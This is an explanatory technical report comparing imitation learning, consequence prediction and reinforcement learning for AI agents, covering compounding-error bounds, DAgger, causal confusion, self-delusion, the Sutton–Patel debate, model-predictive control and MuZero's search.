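# Learning to predict the consequences of one's own actions: does it make AI models more agentic than imitation does?

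## What imitation, prediction and agency mean here

An AI agent is a program that acts in an environment over many steps. It takes an action, such as clicking a link, moving a robot's arm or running a command, then observes the result and acts again. Developers can train a model to do this in several ways. In imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning, they record an expert at work and train the model to reproduce the expert's actions. In consequence prediction, they train it to predict how the environment will respond to an action. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries different actions, and training makes those that led to reward more likely.

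Several researchers believe that predicting consequences separates an agent from a mimic. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued for a version of this view in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a system that predicts the world can check each prediction against what then happens, whereas language models (networks trained to continue text) don't predict how a person will answer them. Patel objected that a language model can forecast what the user is likely to say next if someone asks it to. Their disagreement is partly about facts, but a good part of it is about what "predict" and "agent" mean.

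### One booking, three training signals

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains its training method with the example of an agent learning to book flights on a website. In a recording, a human expert clicks the date field in the search form and enters 14 March. The imitation signal is that this is the right action when the agent has the same form in front of it.

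Now suppose the agent tries an action of its own and enters 31 February. The site returns the form with an error message. The agent can learn to predict this page from the form and the date it typed, so the page is a signal for consequence prediction, and nobody has to label it as good or bad.

When the session ends, the result can serve as a reward if someone can check whether it ended with a ticket. Checking this is often the hard part on real websites. Zhang and colleagues point out that a form may appear to go through while the agent gets no indication of whether it filled in each field correctly.

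The standard notation for such problems comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of choice over time. A state *s* is the situation at one moment, and an action *a* is what the agent does in it. The transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state *s′* after a given action in a given state. The policy π is the part of the system that picks actions: π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*. The reward R(s, a) is a number for how good an action was in a state. Value is the reward to expect from a state onward:

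V(s) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen under the current policy, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Choosing a valid date brings no reward, but it moves the agent to a state of higher value because a booking is now more likely.

The agent never sees the whole state. The airline's seat inventory is on a server, and the agent has only the pages it has visited. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore separates the hidden state from the observation, which is what the environment shows the agent, and lets the policy depend on the full history of observations and actions. Zhang and colleagues more simply let *s* stand for whatever the agent can read, and the formulas below do the same.

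With these terms the three ways of training come down to three objectives:

- Imitation: minimise −Σ log π(a | s), summed over the state-action pairs in the expert's recordings.
- Consequence prediction: minimise −Σ log p(s′ | s, a), summed over the agent's own actions and the states that followed them.
- Reinforcement learning: maximise E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)], the expected return, with actions drawn from the policy and next states from the environment.

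The minus-log terms measure surprise, meaning how low a probability the model gave to what actually happened. If the policy gives the expert's click a probability of 0.8, the loss for that click is about 0.22. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Consequence prediction uses the same kind of loss, but the target is larger. When the state is text, the model has to assign a high probability to each successive piece of the returned page, including any error message.

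Imitation is also a kind of prediction, but the model predicts what an expert would do rather than what would happen after an action. Zhu writes the joint probability of the next action and the next observation as a product of the policy, which imitation trains, and the action-conditioned dynamics, which consequence prediction trains. A language model that learns from a complete transcript of someone using a website, including both pages and clicks, trains on both factors at once.

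Consequence prediction alone therefore does not determine which action an agent takes. A model that predicts this website perfectly would forecast a confirmation page after "Pay now" and an empty basket after "Cancel". Its loss would be equally low in both cases, so the objective does not favour buying the ticket over cancelling. A preference has to come from expert data, a reward, or a stated goal that guides a search procedure. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, follow their prediction stage with ordinary imitation.

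### Capability, goal-directedness and autonomy

People who call one system more agentic than another may have any of three properties in mind. Capability is how often a system completes the tasks it is given. Goal-directedness is how much its choices change when the outcomes it expects from them change. Autonomy is how long and how well it works without human help, including how well it recovers from its own errors.

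A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. A macro that replays a recorded booking may succeed every time on a site that never changes, so it is capable at that one task. But if the cheapest fare moves to another row, the macro still clicks the old position, and a single pop-up window can stop it permanently. A script that reloads an airline's page every hour and restarts itself after a crash can run unattended for a year, but it doesn't book anything or compare possible outcomes.

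Goal-directedness without much capability is the least familiar combination. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and score it as a fraction:

GD = (actual return − return of random actions) / (best return the agent's capabilities allow − return of random actions)

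One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives noisy readings. Suppose random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, careful use of the model's measuring skill would give 17 cm, and the model reaches 16 cm. Its score is 0.5, because 16 cm is halfway between the other two heights. A model that measures badly can score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has, even if its tower is mediocre. Most of the eight models tested, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements.

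This fraction is a useful measure of whether an agent applies its skills, which is slightly different from whether its actions depend on expected outcomes. A well-drilled habit could also score highly on a familiar task. In the psychological account that Everitt and colleagues summarise, habitual behaviour is relatively insensitive to the value of its outcome, while goal-directed behaviour selects actions by their outcomes. One could test the booking agent for this difference by telling it to buy the cheapest ticket, raising the price of the fare that the expert always chose, and seeing whether the agent switches.

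A third measure, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), is how well one can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. Any measure based on behaviour can confuse ability with goals, a problem that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes. An agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it. Conversely, a new training method that improves an agent's skill will often make it look more purposeful.

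*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a scale of autonomy from A.0, complete dependence on a human principal, to A.5, no oversight at all. It places Waymo's self-driving car at A.4, the Go-playing program AlphaGo at A.3 and ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2. In generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, ChatGPT-3.5 ranks above the car, and AlphaGo ranks lowest. The autonomy scale partly reflects how much supervision people keep in place. No training objective can change that directly, but training can change how well an agent would manage without supervision.

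LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the subject differently. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, bases agency on three properties, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment over another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. On this account, a chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only fits the probabilities in its data has no preference, but it acquires one if its designers artificially give one class double weight.

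*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier and longer statement of the scheme, applies it to language models. A model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but software around it can put a goal into the prompt at every turn. The model will then produce what a person with that goal would presumably have written.

LawZero's pillars only partly match capability, goal-directedness and autonomy. Affordances have no counterpart among these three, and a fair comparison holds them constant by giving both agents the same website with the same buttons. Intelligence is close to capability, but it concerns what a system knows and can work out, while capability concerns what it gets done. Autonomy requires some of every pillar. The goal-directedness pillar requires only that a system have some preference, which is a weaker condition than having expected outcomes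 govern each choice. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the predictor they want to the laws of physics, which determine where an apple will fall without any preference about whom it hits. LawZero's proposal for safe AI depends on understanding being separable from preference in this way. If it is, training on consequences should increase intelligence without changing goal-directedness.

### What counts as a world model

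A learned model of consequences is usually called a "world model", but the term also covers other things. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay by Fei-Fei Li and the company's team, sorts world models by function. Renderers make images that look right, simulators reproduce the physical structure of a world, and planners propose actions. Fortune (2026) quotes Li complaining that a video model with beautiful but impossible flames and a physics engine that simulates real combustion "all go by the same name".

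For agents, the most important difference is whether the model takes actions as an input. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that "world model" keeps a fairly precise meaning in reinforcement learning, where it usually refers to a learned transition model paired with a reward predictor. A video generator may also be called a world model, even if it cannot take an action as input and predict what would follow. Zhu explains that a predictor that never sees the action averages over whatever people did in its training data. On the booking site, it would forecast a list of flights after the search form whether the date entered was valid or 31 February, because a list of flights is what usually comes next.

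Researchers who study the internals of neural networks often use "world model" in another sense. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can read a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity. They add conditions to rule out trivial cases, such as when the state is just as easy to read from the input. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network encodes the robot's position on a floor plan. They deliberately don't require the network to be able to simulate what an action would do.

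In this report, a world model is a learned predictor of how the environment changes in response to actions. It may be a separate network or knowledge inside the policy. A video generator that does not take actions as input does not count. Neither does an internal map of the present state, unless the network can also use the map to predict what an action would lead to.

### The question, and four routes to an answer

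Does an agent become more capable, more goal-directed or more autonomous when consequence prediction is added to imitation, or replaces some of it, with the same data and compute? Prediction can't replace all of the imitation, because the agent still needs a way to choose its actions.

It is hard to compare imitation and prediction on equal data. Developers can add a prediction objective to an expert's recording without collecting new data, because the recording already contains the page that followed each click. But to train an agent to predict the results of its own actions, they have to let it interact further with the environment. Zhang and colleagues give their method the same number of training steps as imitation, but the data from the agent's own actions can be up to ten times the size of the expert set. Each prediction example also provides more to learn from. Zhu observes that a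 robot arm's action may consist of seven numbers, while a camera image can contain hundreds of thousands or millions of pixel values. An improvement might therefore come mostly from wider experience or a richer training signal, rather than from an understanding of consequences.

Accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee better choices. In an extreme example from Zhu, a network that compresses every observation into the same code can predict the next code without error, but the code contains no useful information. In a less extreme case, a model might reproduce a page's layout and advertisements accurately but miss the one line that reports a failed payment.

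Consequence prediction could still help in four main ways. In planning, the agent predicts the results of several possible actions and takes the one whose predicted result best serves its goal. In imagined practice, the policy trains by trial and error inside the learned model, so it needs fewer attempts in the real environment. Learning to predict may also improve the policy's internal representations, so that it acts better even if it makes no explicit predictions while acting. Finally, developers can use prediction error as a reward, so that the agent seeks out situations it cannot yet predict.

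## What imitation teaches about consequences, and what it leaves out

A recording of an expert using a website includes the page that followed each click, but ordinary imitation uses these pages only as inputs for choosing the next action. The recording also leaves out the consequences of mistakes the expert didn't make. If the expert never entered an invalid date such as 31 February, the recording contains neither the error message nor an example of how to respond to it.

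### How mistakes add up

A cloned policy that makes a small mistake may end up in a situation that its training data does not cover. There it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything the expert did. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how costly this can become, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Suppose a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

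J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost, π the learned policy and π\* the expert.

With T = 100 steps and an error rate of ε = 0.001, the extra penalty can be as high as 10, out of a possible 100. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, it would be only 0.1. For example, suppose the expert incurs no penalty in a very harsh task, but one wrong action leaves the policy unable to recover, with a penalty of 1 for that step and every later one. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A run with a mistake loses about half its steps on average, so the expected extra penalty is about 4.9. Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples this, to about 18.8.

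Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts by training a policy on the expert's recordings. The policy then acts for itself, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action that the expert would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labels to the dataset, retrains the policy on all of it, and repeats. A policy with error rate ε on the states that it reaches itself satisfies a better bound:

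J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. DAgger's guarantee also adds a constant that does not grow with T. In the example, the extra cost is at most 0.1 if u is 1, and at most 0.5 if u is 5. Entering an invalid date adds little because the site returns the form and an expert would retype the date, whereas buying a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city adds a lot. If a single mistake can ruin all 100 steps, u is 100 and the bound returns to 10.

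DAgger trains a policy to copy an expert's actions in states that the policy's own mistakes produced, without training it to predict consequences. So when an agent trained on its own rollouts does better than a cloned one, the reason may be that it has practised in such states, whether or not it learned to predict anything. DAgger's main drawback is that an expert must be available throughout training.

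### Why longer tasks need not be harder to copy

The T² bound was for years a standard argument against plain copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it is too pessimistic under conditions that are fairly common in deep learning. They analyse imitation with the minus-log loss, which is also the loss that language models train on. Summed over a recording, this loss measures how probable the policy finds the expert's entire sequence of actions. Minimising it therefore limits p, the probability that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run. The two behave identically until the first departure, so the policy loses at most pR, where R is the largest total reward that a run can earn. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, this leads to the bound

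J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

In this formula, J is expected reward instead of cost, n is the number of expert recordings, |Π| is the number of policies training could choose from, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The formula does not include the length of the task. If the only reward is 1 for a completed booking, then R = 1, and a longer form does not by itself require more recordings. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T, and the loss grows in proportion to T rather than T².

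The older bound is still correct. It assumes a constant error rate per step, so a longer task gives the policy more chances to go wrong. At 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one error is 9.5% in a run of 100 steps and 18% in a run of 200. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of recordings, and show that p then need not rise with the length of the task.

Their result assumes that the set of candidate policies includes the expert's and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. Under these assumptions, they prove that no method that queries the expert during training, including DAgger, can improve on the bound for every class of policies. If the expert acts partly at random and every step earns reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of T, even if the learner can query the expert. Dependence on length can also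 return if no candidate policy matches the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues also construct cases where querying the expert helps for reasons unrelated to length, such as when the expert's first move is very hard to copy but a mistake in it is easy to correct at the next step.

Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with their theory. They used reinforcement learning to train an expert that makes a simulated figure walk, then cloned it with a network of the same design, so that an exact copy was possible. The gap between expert and clone did not grow with the length of the walk. In the Atari game Beamrider, the gap shrank slightly as the game got longer. It grew with length in a small language task, where the model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. They think this is because the expert has to be more complex to handle longer strings.

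Task length is therefore a weaker argument for consequence prediction than the T² bound suggests. But human experts fit the assumptions less well than trained networks do, because people act inconsistently and often know things that the recording leaves out.

### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can match the expert's actions closely and still rely on the wrong part of what it sees. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical driving networks. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Braking lasts for many video frames, so the light predicts braking very well in recordings of a human driver. The first network therefore learns to brake when the light is on. It does well on the recordings, but when it drives, the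 light stays off until the network itself brakes, so it fails to stop for a pedestrian. The second network has to use the road, and it drives well.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in the game Pong by printing the previous action on the screen as a small number. The clones that saw the number predicted held-out expert moves better, but scored lower when they played. They also point to earlier results by Wang and colleagues from simulated driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared policies with and without access to the car's past positions:

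| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at held-out human driving (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely, but the policy that was worse at predicting the human drove better on all three measures, so a developer who selected the policy with the lowest imitation loss would have picked the worse driver.

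To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. They then run it in the environment with different subsets, and either favour the subsets that earn the most reward or ask an expert what to do in states where the subsets lead to different actions. Both methods supply evidence that the recordings lack, such as what a driver should do when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off.

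This problem still affects robots. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common form, in which a policy that sees a history of observations learns to repeat its previous action. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe another. They trained a small network to correct a large robot model whose weights stay fixed, by having it predict the human operator's action minus the large model's action. If the small network also receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and it then has to learn the whole task from a handful of corrections. The researchers prove that more data does not remove this solution. Without that input, two hours of human data raised the success rate on a socket-insertion task from 10.0% for the uncorrected model to 53.3%.

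Guo and colleagues call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They also note that some researchers reject the causal explanation and instead blame the change in the states a policy encounters once its own actions affect its inputs. Under either explanation, one cannot detect the fault from the recordings alone.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

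Imitation also leads to faulty forecasts when a model learns from someone who knew more than it does. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and either arrangement is equally likely. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert was told.

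A model trained on both the expert's actions and their results learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. This is true of the expert, but when the model chooses a box itself, it picks at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is 1/2.

In symbols, let θ be the location of the prize and *a* the box that someone opens:

- Watching the expert: P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1
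- Acting without the tip: P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

Both sums run over the two possible locations. The expert opening box 1 is strong evidence that the prize is there, so P(θ | a) assigns all the probability to that box. If the model opens box 1 at random, its choice is no evidence of where the prize is, so each location keeps its original probability P(θ). The notation do(a) marks an action that does not depend on its usual causes.

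Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion. They also imagine a fast-food chatbot that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it is tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when asked a moment later. The chatbot makes this mistake because it treats its own statement as information about the menu.

The box model was trained to predict results, and it predicts the expert's results perfectly. So adding the expert's observations to the training targets does not always teach a model the consequences of its own actions. The same could happen on the booking site if the expert clicks "Pay with miles" only after checking on another device that the account has enough miles. A model trained on these recordings would predict a confirmation page after that click for any account. Data from the model's own actions would correct such errors. In the box example, twenty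 random openings would reveal about ten frogs, while the expert's recordings contain none.

The fault disappears if the model can see what the expert knew, for instance if the booking page displays the balance of miles. Ortega and colleagues note that observations often contain enough information for this, which limits the damage in practice. Some methods label each recording with its final result and then have the model produce the actions that go with a good result. This doesn't solve the problem in general, because asking for a good result doesn't give the model the information the expert had, such as which box contains a prize.

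Researchers disagree about how closely self-delusion relates to the brake-light problem. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats both as cases of a hidden common cause, which in the brake-light problem is the pedestrian, who causes both the braking and the light. Ortega and colleagues say that self-delusion is unrelated to confounding in the observations. The two problems do affect an agent differently. The driving network takes the wrong action, while the box model chooses as well as anyone could without the tip and is wrong only in its forecast. A wrong forecast can still do harm later, for example if an agent is so sure a payment went through that it never checks.

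### Sutton's case against imitation

Language models start out by imitating human text, so the same questions apply to them. In the interview with Patel, Sutton's central claim was that people have a model of the world, while language models only mimic people. On this view, the next token (a word or piece of a word) is an action the model should take, not the world's response to an action.

Sutton also argued that next-token prediction is not a goal, because predicting tokens does not influence them. Without a goal, in his view, there is no right thing to say, and so nothing to check the model's knowledge against. He also used "prediction" in a strict sense, in which a system predicts something only if it would change when the prediction failed. A language model in use may forecast a reply when asked to, but its weights don't change if the actual reply is unexpected.

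Sutton's preferred agent has four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception component that works out the current state, and a transition model, which is a world model in the sense used here. The transition model learns from everything the agent senses, and reward is only a small part of that.

Silver and Sutton (2025) turn this view into a research programme in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want agents to learn continuously over months or years instead of in short conversations, and to act through sensors and software as well as dialogue. They also want rewards to come from an action's effects, such as how a cake tasted to someone who ate it, instead of an expert's guess from reading the recipe. An agent rewarded according to the expert's guess cannot discover recipes that the expert underrates. The agents would plan with a world model. A health assistant might use one to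 predict how a user's sleep and heart rate would change after it recommended a gym or a podcast.

Silver and Sutton argue against relying on human data mainly because imitation alone probably cannot take AI beyond human ability in many important fields. Developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong agent, and existing data cannot contain theorems or scientific breakthroughs beyond current human understanding. Human data also contains human errors. An agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and better theories came only from testing ideas against the world. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning with a proof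 checker. AlphaProof is good evidence that experience can take a system far beyond its demonstrations, but it learned by imitation first. The essay is a proposal and reports no new experiments.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they base their plans on what they call the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge will always be a rough approximation that it has to keep updating. Javed accepts that agents should practise in simulators, but wants them to learn these simulators from their own experience so that they can correct the simulators when a prediction fails.

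The main technical obstacle is that training a network on one new example can damage what it learned before. Oak Lab plans to give every weight its own learned rate of change, so that most weights barely move, and to keep adding new random units so that the network can keep learning. Sutton and Javed gave no results for the full system.

Sutton and Javed took a milder position on imitation than Sutton had in the earlier interview. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and Javed accepted any amount of pre-training as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton also said that nobody in the field had learned a model and then planned with it, but DeepMind's MuZero did so in board games and Atari games. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovers for itself.

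### The replies from Patel and Sutskever

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that imitation and learning from experience work together. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds. If a randomly initialised network would solve an olympiad problem once in a trillion attempts, training would almost never have a success to reward. If imitation of human text raises the rate to one in fifty, the same training has enough successes to learn from. Patel points out that models trained this way have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written entire applications, which reinforcement learning could not have achieved from scratch.

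Go is a partial counterexample. AlphaGo first trained on human games, but its successor AlphaZero used none and became stronger. Patel replies that AlphaGo was superhuman anyway, so the human data did not prevent success even if it later became unnecessary. Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, and a beginner playing against itself wins about half its games, while few real tasks reward a beginner that often.

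During pre-training, the text continues as its human author wrote it, whatever the model predicts, so the model never sees the results of its own choices. Patel therefore goes too far in calling imitation a form of reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. Patel does agree that nobody specifically trains language models to predict how their actions will affect the world.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, defended text prediction in Patel's 2023 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He argued that a model has to understand the reality that produced a text, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote it, to predict the next token well enough. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a transcript in which a student questions a physics professor. To predict the professor's answer accurately, a model has to predict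 how the professor will understand the question and apply their knowledge of physics. Sutskever thought such a model could even surpass the people it learned from, if someone asked it what a person with much greater insight would do.

This argument shows that a perfect predictor of text would need a lot of knowledge about the world. It is less clear how much of that knowledge a real model acquires, since learning shallower patterns also reduces the loss. Sutskever may have changed his mind about how far this approach can go. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, his later remarks undermine the case that scaling up language models will lead to artificial general intelligence.

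### What human text contains

Human text records many actions together with their results, so a language model can learn a lot about consequences without acting. On a programming forum, someone posts a command, the error message it produced and the change that fixed it. A chess database records the moves of each game and the final score. Even an ordinary conversation contains questions followed by the other person's responses, which a model trained on the transcript learns to predict. Researchers have also found signs of world models in networks that nobody trained to predict outcomes. Sutton's claim that language models can predict only what a person would say is therefore too strong.

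But the actions in human text were taken by people rather than by the model, and the writers often knew things they did not write down, as in the example of the two boxes. A model also makes its own mistakes, such as calling a function that has a plausible name but does not exist. Human text covers the general rule that this causes an error, but not what the error will do in the particular program the model is writing. Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis is most convincing for details like these, which no training set could include in advance.

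A model can learn some of these details while it works, by reading the error message and adjusting its next step. Patel regards this as a limited form of the continual learning Sutton wants, but the model's weights do not change, and what it learned is usually lost when the session ends.

Reinforcement learning updates a model's weights based on the results of its own actions, so Patel considers Sutton's description not strictly accurate for current models, which have had a lot of such training. But a reward for success or failure supplies at most one bit of information per attempt, and an attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens. The error messages and web pages the model sees along the way affect what it does next, but it is not trained to predict them. One obvious change would be to fine-tune the model on everything it observes. Patel had heard from researchers that the simplest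 version of this does not work well, though Zhang and colleagues report gains over imitation from training agents to predict the results of their own actions.

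## Choosing actions with a learned model

Planning is the most direct way to use a model of consequences, and it does not require a trained policy. The model predicts results but does not rank them, so planning also needs a way to score the predicted results.

### Model-predictive control

The standard form of this procedure is model-predictive control, or MPC. Control engineers apply it to systems whose equations they know, and a learned network can take the place of the equations. The loop has five steps:

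1. Propose several sequences of actions, each a fixed number of steps long. This number is the planning horizon.
2. Use the model to predict where each sequence would lead from the current state.
3. Score each predicted result.
4. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence.
5. Observe what actually happened, and start again from there.

Suppose the booking agent has two clicks left and two options for each. Its model predicts these results:

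| First click | Second click | Predicted price | Bags included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fare | Continue | €60 | 0 |
| Basic fare | Add a bag | €100 | 1 |
| Standard fare | Continue | €85 | 1 |
| Standard fare | Add a bag | €125 | 2 |

If the goal is the cheapest ticket with at least one bag, the best plan is to click "Standard fare" and then "Continue", which costs €85. An agent that looked only one click ahead for the lowest price would choose the basic fare and end up paying €100. The planning agent clicks "Standard fare" and reads the next page. If the page shows that this fare no longer includes a bag, the agent makes a new plan that adds one.

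Now suppose the passenger has no luggage. The best plan becomes "Basic fare" and "Continue", for €60. The first click changes without any retraining, and the model's predictions stay the same. A policy cloned from travellers who always took a bag would probably keep choosing the standard fare. A planner is therefore goal-directed by design, but its goal comes from whoever wrote the score.

Searching for a good plan gets harder as plans get longer. With two options per step, there are four possible sequences of two steps but more than a million of twenty. A robot's actions are continuous, so a planner cannot list them. Many systems instead use the cross-entropy method, which draws action sequences at random from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps those with the best predicted results, moves the distribution towards them, and repeats this several times.

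The score is often a distance to a picture of the goal. In Zhu's notation, the planner solves

minimise E[dist(z₍ₜ₊H₎, z_g)] over the actions aₜ, …, a₍ₜ₊H₋₁₎

Here H is the planning horizon, z₍ₜ₊H₎ is the model's prediction of the situation after H steps, in the compressed form that a network uses for images, and z_g is the goal picture in the same form. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) criticises this arrangement. It points out that developers of every deployed world model that predicts such representations write the distance function by hand after training, and that a plain distance does not distinguish the parts of the representation that matter for the task from those that don't. A robot might reduce the distance by placing its arm as in the picture while the cup is still in the wrong place. The paper proposes a model whose training objective also serves as its planning score.

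### MuZero's search

A planner doesn't have to look as far ahead if it can estimate the value of the states it predicts. In the booking example, suppose a network has learned that the cheapest ticket with a bag costs €100 from the basic-fare page and €85 from the standard-fare page. The agent can then choose correctly by predicting only one click ahead.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, combines value estimates with a learned model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe its three parts:

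- Representation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ) turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
- Dynamics: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) takes a hidden state and a possible action, and gives a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- Prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ) gives a policy and a value for a hidden state.

To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures that starts from s⁰. Each simulation follows a path down the tree. At each state, it favours actions that the policy gives a high probability, that have led to high values so far, or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches an untried action, the dynamics network computes the next hidden state, and the prediction network estimates that state's value. The search then uses this estimate to update the value of every action on the path. On the booking site, early simulations might find a value of −100 for "Basic fare"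 and −85 for "Standard fare", so most later simulations would explore the standard fare. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. It then picked an action according to how often the search had tried each one.

For training, MuZero takes a recorded game, feeds five of the actions into the dynamics network one after another, and compares its predictions with what followed:

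loss = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted reward with the actual reward u. The second compares the predicted value with z. In board games, z is the final result, and in Atari it is a sum of later rewards plus a value estimate. The third term compares the predicted policy with π, the policy that the search produced at that point in the game. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

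MuZero never predicts an observation, so its hidden states can leave out anything that does not affect reward, value or policy. On the booking site, such a model would have to track the price and the number of bags, but it could ignore the advertisements. However, its value estimates apply to only one reward. If MuZero had learned to find the cheapest ticket with a bag, it would need further training to find the cheapest ticket for a passenger without one. A planner with a more general model and a separate score would not need that training.

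MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, even though MuZero had to learn the effects of rules that AlphaZero was given. Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. The best earlier method, R2D2, used no model and reached 1,921% with nearly twice as many frames of play. Schrittwieser and colleagues also retrained MuZero's network on the game Ms. Pacman with a model-free objective and no search. This version learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score.

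### How much of the benefit comes at decision time

MuZero uses its search for three purposes. The search produces better targets for the policy to learn from, it chooses the moves in the training games, and it chooses the moves in the final test. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched these uses on and off separately. They tested eight tasks, including Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, several arcade games and three simulated bodies. In their results, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of full MuZero:

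| Search for learning targets | Search for moves in training | Search for moves in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Search therefore helped mostly during training. An agent that trained with search but acted directly from its policy kept about 90% of the full score. Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen the same thing in Atari and suggested that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. Searching at test time helped a lot only in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and in Go.

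The searches could also be shallow. Even in Go and Sokoban, agents that looked only two steps ahead during training performed reasonably well. More search sometimes hurt performance. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents 625 simulations per move, several times the usual number, the median score fell by 4.7 percentage points. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator raised scores by a median of only about 2 points.

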